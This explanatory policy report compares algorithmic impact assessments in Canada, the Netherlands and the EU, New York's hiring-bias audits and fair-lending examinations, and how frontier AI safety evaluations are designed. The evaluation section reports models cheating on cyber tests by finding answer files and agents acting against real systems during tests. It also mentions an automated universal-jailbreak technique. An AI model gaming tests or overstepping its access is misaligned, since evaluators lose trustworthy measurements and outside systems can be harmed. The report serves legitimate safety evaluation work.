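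Expert review is potentially a better check. Departments could once meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The 2024 proposals dropped that option because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover the technical and ethical issues that reviews under the directive are meant to address. Under the proposals, reviewers would also examine the impact assessment as well as the system. However, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that review is required only from Level II upward. A department that underestimates its system's impact and rates it Level I therefore also avoids the review most likely to catch the mistake.

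The Secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. It gives no reason for this instruction, which is harder to defend. The instruction is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no points for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can make a project look less risky than it is. Suppose the team behind the invented project cannot answer two risk questions whose true answers would add four points each. Its score would be 82, or 49%, instead of 90, which would put the project at Level II without any deduction.

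The instruction makes some sense at the start of design, when many details are undecided and the department will repeat the assessment later. But the Secretariat doesn't limit the instruction to the first assessment. Giving unknown risks the highest score in the second assessment would at least encourage departments to investigate them.

### A claims system just below the line

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system called Machine Learning Workload shows how much can depend on one answer. The department runs Employment Insurance, Canada's benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these recalculations have come in each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. For claims that have ended or gone dormant,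 the system predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change and let staff concentrate on the others.

The department gave the system 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The maximum risk score was 126 when the department published the assessment in 2024, according to an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the risk score, so the system scored 24%, which is Level I. Three more risk points would have raised it to 26%, which is Level II.

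The department answered "no" to the question of whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. A "yes" would have added three points, as the immigration department's assessment on the same version of the questionnaire shows. The department had answered "yes" to this question before, in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-off model that sorted an older backlog of the same kind of claims into the same three categories. That assessment came out at Level II.

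There may be a good reason for the change, but the form had no space to give one. At Level I, the department did not have to obtain and publish an expert review, notify the public in plain language, or analyse how the system affected people of different genders and backgrounds, all of which Level II would have required. It reported that it had consulted nobody outside the federal government and had not done the gender-based analysis of its data. Employment and Social Development Canada still lists the system among those it uses.

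The written explanations are also thin. Officials had to justify their ratings in six places. In three of them, including those on rights and equality, they pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and "thereby easing the workload on officers". Two more answers shared a different paragraph, also about officers' work. Only the answer on economic interests addressed what might happen to a claimant. Officials wrote there that, in the worst case, the system could label a claim "no change" when the person was entitled to more money.

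According to that answer, the model correctly identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%". In the earlier assessment, however, the department estimated that only about 10% of recalculations change anything. If the same is true here, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time. The 90% may well refer to something more impressive, but readers can't tell because the assessment has no breakdown of the errors.

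In the earlier assessment, the median loss to a wrongly classified claimant was $300 and the average was $900. Suppose the newer system closes 100,000 recalculations, 10% of them wrongly, and half of those mistakes leave the claimant underpaid. Then 5,000 people lose an average of $900, or $4.5 million in all. "Little to no impact" might fairly describe the typical loss, but an average so far above the median means that some people lose much more. The questionnaire also has nowhere to enter the total loss.

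As safeguards, the department's staff check a random sample of the closed cases and will recalculate if the claimant inquires. But claimants who don't know that a recalculation was pending are unlikely to inquire. The officials who reviewed the directive in 2024 proposed requiring public notice at Level I as well, to strengthen transparency and accountability.

### Discussion in place of a score

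The Dutch method is called IAMA, the Dutch initials for an impact assessment of human rights and algorithms. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, and Amsterdam later used it on an algorithm for screening welfare applications. A group meets to work through a list of questions and records its answers and reasons. The recommended participants vary by question and include managers, data scientists, lawyers and people who know the field, and sometimes interest groups or a panel of citizens.

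The questions come in four parts. The group first discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm and which public values are at stake, then the data and the type of algorithm, and then how staff will use and supervise the results.

The fourth part covers fundamental rights in seven steps. The group identifies the rights that the algorithm affects, looks for laws that specifically protect them, and judges how serious the infringement would be. It then states the algorithm's goals, considers whether the algorithm would achieve them, and looks for less intrusive ways to achieve them. Finally, it decides whether the goals justify the infringement. A serious infringement needs a strong justification. The group can conclude that the organisation should change the algorithm or give it up.

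If officials put the Canadian claims system through these steps, they would probably discuss the right to social security. They would have to ask whether a less intrusive method was available, such as writing to claimants before closing their cases, and explain why a faster service justified leaving some people underpaid. They might well approve the system, since clearing the backlog helps claimants whose benefits need correcting. But they would struggle to answer these questions by repeating a paragraph about staff workload, at least if someone was willing to object.

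Much depends on that person, because a group made up entirely of people who want the algorithm can talk itself into approving it. The group has no threshold to meet, and its conclusions trigger no fixed duties. Two groups could also reach different verdicts on the same system, and an outsider would have trouble showing that either was wrong.

### The EU's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. AI used in critical infrastructure is exempt. The Act classes CV-scoring tools as high-risk, but the retailer in the earlier hiring example would not have to do an assessment because it is a private employer. EU lawmakers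 have since changed when the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

Before first use, the organisation must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

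The organisation using the system sends the results of the assessment to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when anything it covers changes. In similar cases, the organisation may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. If a data protection assessment already covers some of the same points, the new assessment supplements it. Public bodies also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration.

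Article 27 does not include a scoring system or, as IAMA does, instructions for a discussion. An organisation could hold a series of meetings with the people affected, or one employee could write the whole assessment alone. The Act's preamble encourages organisations to involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but the article does not require it. Civil society groups want more than this. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) calls for active public participation in these assessments and for transparency mechanisms that help people oversee and enforce them.

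The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire. A template should make assessments easier to compare and cheaper for small public bodies to complete. It could also encourage pasted answers like those in the Canadian claims assessment, particularly if nobody at the authority has time to read them closely.

### What each choice gains and loses

Canada's score is useful partly because outsiders can check it. Anyone who reads the claims assessment can see that one answer made the difference between Level I and Level II, and can challenge that answer. The score also creates definite obligations, so a department at Level III can't argue that its system is too simple to need a human decision-maker. Scoring a system takes less time than holding a series of meetings, which matters to a government with many minor systems.

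A drawback of the Canadian tool is that it adds points for very different things into one total. A serious threat to one group's rights counts for no more than the same number of points for connecting to other IT systems. While a single unjustified infringement can be enough to stop a project in an IAMA discussion, no score in the Canadian tool rules a system out. At Level IV, a department can still go ahead if it gets approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The 2024 review proposed using other government policies to deal with unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime.

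Article 27 does more than the Canadian score to connect each harm to a group of people and to a plan for responding if it occurs. It also involves an authority outside the organisation. But it has no scale of severity, and the duties to oversee and monitor a high-risk system are the same whatever the assessment finds.

A government could combine these methods by using a score to set minimum duties for every system and requiring a recorded discussion with the people affected whenever any one right is at serious risk, whatever the total score. Canada's 2025 revision moved slightly in this direction by giving officials more space to explain impacts and safeguards, but a department can still move down a level without consulting anyone its system affects.

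## Whether required assessments are done and acted on

The Canadian claims system shows how a department can complete the required assessment and still avoid closer scrutiny. Other organisations may skip the assessment, or do it and ignore the result. The most detailed evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software.

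The law has a poor record for four reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and an unfavourable audit could help someone sue them. The city has hardly checked whether employers comply, and the law doesn't require them to stop using a tool, whatever the audit finds.

### The impact ratio

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

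The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants with these results:

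| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 114 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |

Women as a whole pass at 34.8% and men at 39.2%, a ratio of 0.89. Black applicants pass at 34% and white applicants at 39%, a ratio of 0.87. Both ratios are above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so an audit that checked sex and race separately would have missed the low rate for Black women.

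### Employers decide whether the law covers them

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

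Some of the 95% of employers may not have been breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. The retailer in the earlier example would probably be covered, because its recruiters normally read only high-scoring CVs. If it told them to read every CV and give the score no more weight than work experience, it could fall outside the law.

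An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Some employers send the notice only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

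The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The law was also only a few months old. But surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, and it seems unlikely that so few of these employers used a tool the law was meant to cover. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and that employers file their audits in one public repository.

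Canada also lacks a usable denominator for a compliance rate. In November 2025 the federal government published its first register of AI systems. It lists 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies, and 86% of them are for internal use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full register. Dividing the number of impact assessments on the government's open data website by 409 would not give a compliance rate.

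But the two lists cover different things. The register includes systems still in development and systems that play no part in decisions about individuals, neither of which needs a published assessment. The duty to assess covers simple if-then programs that a department might not regard as AI, but not systems from before April 2020. One assessment can also cover two tools.

Leaving out the internal systems would reduce the total to about 57, but it would not solve the problem, because a system that staff use internally can still affect the public. The employment insurance system, for example, affects how much money claimants receive. If, hypothetically, departments had published 40 assessments, the rate would be 10% with the internal systems included and 70% without them, and neither figure would be right.

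The register's descriptions don't help much in sorting the systems. Das and colleagues found that the descriptions focus on technical features and include little about staff discretion, training or how officials handle uncertain results. Readers often need this information to tell whether a system shapes decisions about people. The government could easily fix this by stating in each entry whether the duty applies and linking to the assessment.

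### A bad result can be used in court

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from New York employers' published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories but took it down before the study's search began.

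These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors were talking about tools, while the nine low results are individual ratios. The 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could all come from one tool or from as many as nine tools.

Even so, nine is a small number. Suppose a fair tool passes 40% of every group. If an auditor compares a group of 200 applicants with a group of 300, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 3% of the time. With only 50 people in the smaller group, this happens about 14% of the time. Large samples make such chance results rare, and the city lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. Both rules could help explain the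 good results, but the small number of low ratios, together with what the auditors said, makes selective publication seem likely.

Employers have a reason to be selective about publishing, because anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination, including the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, can use a published low ratio as evidence. If they publish nothing, they risk a city fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

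Suppose that publishing a low ratio raises the chance of a lawsuit by ten percentage points, and that the lawsuit would cost $500,000. Publishing then has an expected cost of $50,000. Hiding the audit is cheaper unless the chance of receiving the maximum fine of $547,500 is above about 9% (50,000/547,500). The $500,000 figure is reasonable, since the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, was for $365,000, before legal fees and bad publicity. Raising the fine will not change the result if the city never catches anyone.

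Lawmakers could instead protect organisations that test their systems. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required annual impact assessments for high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, these assessments were among the conditions for a "safe harbor" against enforcement by the state's attorney general. This would have given companies a legal reason to do the assessments, even though they also had one to avoid them.

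Colorado dropped its requirement for AI impact assessments before it took effect. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, a federal lawsuit followed, and the attorney general said he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that does not require impact assessments. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that a bipartisan legislative committee had recommended it.

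The new act mainly covers transparency and consumers' rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The repeal shows that a duty to do impact assessments can be politically fragile even after it becomes law. It is not evidence that the assessments fail, because no company ever had to do one under the old act.

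A Connecticut law passed in 2026 requires employers to notify applicants and employees about automated tools from October 2027, but not to audit the tools. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that if someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives careful employers some reason to test, although it offers less certainty than a safe harbour. An employer that tests, finds a problem and does nothing could be worse off than one that never tested.

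### Complaints, checks and examinations

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. Few people are in a position to complain, because an applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The department received two complaints in the law's first two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

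That number is almost no evidence of how many employers broke the law. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The Comptroller published these findings in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them.

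The auditors did not establish that all 17 potential violations were actual violations, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The auditors attributed it to city staff not using their own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office about possible violations, although the office was available to help.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council about five months before the audit appeared that her department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". It had received no new resources for the law and took what she called an "education-first approach". She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints. In its reply to the auditors, the department accepted most of their recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, write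 down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

The department has changed since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it will have to divide its attention between these and hiring audits.

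US lending shows how companies respond to regular inspections. Federal laws have prohibited discrimination in credit for about 50 years, and lenders have used algorithms for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by these laws said it had a unit responsible for compliance.

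These lenders generally begin by rating a model's risk, which depends largely on how directly it affects customers. Staff then review the model's variables and look for proxies for race and other protected characteristics. Some lenders keep lists of green, yellow and red variables. Green ones have a clear connection to creditworthiness, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are barred from models. The riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, are also tested for their effects on different groups. Lenders can then change a model in response to a finding before any customer encounters it.

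Black and colleagues conclude that examinations by regulators have been the main reason lenders do this work. Financial regulators can inspect a lender without suspecting discrimination. If they find a weakness, they can direct the lender to correct it, and they can begin formal proceedings if it doesn't. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, by contrast, acts almost entirely on complaints. People can sue over discrimination in either field, so the threat of lawsuits alone does not explain why lenders have these programmes and many employers do not.

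This comparison is limited because banks differ from employers in many other ways, including their long experience of statistical models. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people, and those who agreed to talk may have worked at more conscientious firms. The interviews also cannot show that borrowers were treated more fairly. Lenders varied widely in how they tested for discrimination and how hard they searched for a less discriminatory model, and fair lending staff had to contend with competing business interests.

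The federal government is now weakening these protections, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for unintentional discriminatory effects from its main rule on equal credit. This may provide a better test of why lenders keep their programmes. If lenders drop them, that would support the view that examinations kept the programmes going. If the programmes survive, habit or the fear of lawsuits probably matters more than the interviewees thought.

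### Results that oblige nobody to stop

Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, but the tool in the earlier table could stay in use. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes the 0.75 ratio for Black women has met the law's requirements. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to invoke them.

The law's designers hoped that applicants would use the audits to avoid biased tools, and that employers would then choose fairer ones. But the students in the 2023 study often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the published reports explained its figures well enough to guide a decision. Employers don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires it, so an applicant's only sure way to avoid a tool may be not to apply. Even a clear report would not show whether the employer's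 human recruiters are more biased than its software.

The law has led at least one employer to stop using such tools for jobs in New York. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped in order to comply, and that it used the tools elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider whether they need the software. But this employer was reacting to the duty itself rather than to a finding of bias, and nobody knows whether its New York applicants are now treated more fairly.

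Wright and colleagues suggest an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. The audit's results would then have some consequences, but employers with bad results would also have another reason to hide them, so the law would need much stronger enforcement. A tool could also miss the minimum by chance. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.58 to 0.97, so the tool's true ratio could easily be above 0.8.

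Canada's questionnaire has no disqualifying score either, and New York City has regulated its own AI tools no more strictly than those of employers. A state audit in August 2026 found that risk assessments of the city's tools took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to City & State (2026). The New York City Council (2025) had already passed bills to create an independent office that would audit and regulate agencies' tools and publish a list of those it had assessed before use.

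A regulator could follow the example of bank examiners, who can require a lender to correct a weakness before they resort to formal proceedings. It may not need the power to ban a tool outright. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 might have to repeat the audit on a larger sample and look for a less discriminatory way to screen applicants. It would have to suspend the tool only if the result held up and the employer had done nothing about it.

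## How a safety evaluation before release is designed

Developers of frontier models mostly design their own tests and use the results to apply safety policies that they also wrote, whereas New York's hiring law specifies which ratio auditors must calculate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the aim of these tests as finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

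There is no standard way to design a safety evaluation before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices called the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature". An international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good practice only in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

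### From a threat scenario to tasks

The designer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm, what skills and resources they have, and how they would go about it. A narrow scenario makes it easier to choose tasks and interpret the score, so it suits a danger that experts already understand. A broad scenario takes more work to test but is less likely to miss a threat.

The tasks should represent the hardest steps in the scenario. Suppose a criminal with basic computer skills wants to break into a hospital's network and has to complete four steps. Without AI, the chances of completing each step after the one before are 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%, so the chance of completing all four is:

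0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.6%

A model that raises the easiest step from 90% to 99% increases the total only to about 4%, while one that raises the hardest step from 10% to 40% increases it to 14.4%. A high score on the easy steps is therefore little cause for alarm, and a low score on the hardest step is fairly reassuring.

Testers rely on experts to identify the hardest steps, and experts can be wrong. In a laboratory trial described below, researchers expected novices to have trouble growing cells, but more than half of those working without AI succeeded.

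### The main types of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions. A tester gives the model hundreds of questions and scores the answers automatically, so the test is easy to repeat on every new version. Question sets are useful for identifying models too weak to be a concern and for spotting sudden changes between versions. But experts usually write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice using the model would have to work out what to ask.

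In a long agent task, the model uses software tools to complete many steps on its own. These tasks suit scenarios in which the AI does most of the work, as in hacking. AISI has tested seven models on extended attacks against two simulated computer networks, and in spring 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish. Long agent tasks take longer to build and run than question sets, and a failure may be due to the tools rather than the model.

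Red-teaming by experts is the best way to find problems that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. A failure they find is good evidence that the danger exists. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried.

Tests of safeguards measure whether filters and refusals stop misuse, and how much they obstruct other users. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, and 100 of them intend harm. A filter that blocks 99% of the malicious users and 2% of the innocent ones will stop 99 malicious users and about 20,000 innocent ones. The developer will want to loosen the filter, and the tester must then find out how many of those 99 the looser filter lets through.

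Testers also need to attack the filter. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks and worked against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are inputs that get many kinds of forbidden request past a model's safeguards. If anyone can download the model, testers should also check whether further training removes the protection. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering the training data of downloadable protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training.

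Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Only a randomised trial measures it directly. Such trials are most useful when a person has to do the work, as in a laboratory. But they are slow, so a company a few weeks from release will rarely have time for one.

Developers often combine these methods. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) covers tests including knowledge questions, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Anthropic was among the developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out dangerous uplift. Evaluators can't test every model this thoroughly. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best then available.

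### Choosing a comparison

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Comparing a model with human experts shows whether it could replace scarce expertise. Comparing it with an earlier model requires fewer resources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This approach saves work on less capable models, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

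The natural way to measure uplift is to compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, made this comparison in the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with potentially dangerous laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

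The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. All had four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 people, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented the main skills involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The instructions gave the goal of each task but not the method. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group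 had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial found no benefit on its main measure, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

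Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also took about six days less. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

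The models themselves appear to have been a limitation. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

A weak effect on novices in 2025 does not rule out a greater risk from later models. Newer models and specialised biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back, and people are getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

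The trial provides even less evidence about experts. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model that misleads a novice might save an expert weeks. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, so their successes may make the whole process look easier for a novice than it would be.

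The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This is a possible conflict of interest, but Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group, so a funder would have had little opportunity to influence the analysis.

### How hard to push the model

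Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. They can give it better instructions, software tools, extra training or more computing time. The right amount of effort depends on the attacker in the scenario. Trial participants with four hours' training will probably get less out of a model than a professional tester.

Computing time alone can change the verdict. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. If an attacker can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success, the chance of at least one is:

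1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Standard evaluations limit how much computation a model can use. AISI reported in 2026 that raising these limits changes how capable models appear, which tasks they can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A fixed limit is convenient for comparing models, but for a safety decision it makes more sense to keep raising the limit until the score stops improving or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker could afford.

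Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Active Site used models without filters to find out what the models could do for people. Tests with the filters on show what an ordinary customer could get, but they provide little evidence about what someone could get by stealing the model or finding a jailbreak. A developer needs both kinds of result, but outside testers are limited to the access the developer gives them.

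### Setting the threshold in advance

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system requires stronger safeguards. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. All the policies in METR's original comparison, from August 2024, used capability thresholds. They covered dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that can copy itself without human help, and automated AI research.

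A policy describes a threshold in words, so someone has to decide which numerical test results count as reaching it, preferably before seeing them.

A developer that waits for a trial's result before choosing a rule for adding safeguards can get whichever answer it prefers. Active Site's trial, for example, showed no statistically significant uplift on its main outcome, so a developer that adds safeguards only if uplift is significant would add none. But the confidence interval extends to 2.62, so it doesn't exclude a doubling of the success rate. A developer that adds safeguards unless the interval excludes a doubling would therefore add them.

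The two rules also give developers different incentives. If safeguards are required only after uplift is proven, a developer benefits from running a small trial that is unlikely to prove anything. If they are required until a large uplift is ruled out, the developer has a reason to pay for a bigger trial. This second, stricter rule will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, but it seems better for harms that could kill many people. Anthropic reasoned similarly in its decision on Claude Opus 4.

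Leaving a margin is also sensible, because users may find ways to get more out of a model after release. If experts think a score of 50% would be dangerous, and better tools might add 15 percentage points within a year, the developer should act at 35%.

Developers can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds in 2026, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A revision may reflect a better understanding of the danger, but it is harder to trust if it comes just before a model would have crossed the old threshold.

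### Running, scoring and reporting

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. Restricting internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, so the model may seem less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

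Automatic scoring works well when a task has a definite answer. For open-ended work, testers can use human graders, who are expensive, or another AI model, whose reliability they have to check. Scores can also be misleading because models cheat, which AISI has found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model might find a file containing the answer instead of breaking into the system. Its score would then overstate its hacking ability, so testers need to read the record of what it did.

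Unexpected problems sometimes force testers to change the scoring rules. After the trial, Active Site lowered its standard for virus production by a factor of five because it had provided too little of some materials. It did so before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so the change could not have been meant to favour either group.

A useful report would state, for example, that a model solved 12 of 40 tasks (30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 45%), with 20 attempts at each task and the safeguards off. If the threshold were 40%, readers could see that the result did not establish whether the model was below it. The interval covers only chance variation, not the possibility that better tools would have raised the score to 60%, so the report should also describe how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

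### From expert teams to a safeguard decision

Anthropic's latest biology evaluation shows how a company applies a threshold. The CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In the CB-2 scenario, a well-resourced team uses a model in place of the rare expertise it would need to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

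In November Anthropic released version 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams, including specialists, used the new model on research problems. One problem concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Both were presumably harmless substitutes for work on weapons.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. If the teams took the full 16 hours, or two working days, then by the graders' estimate the model made them about seven and a half times as fast.

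But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

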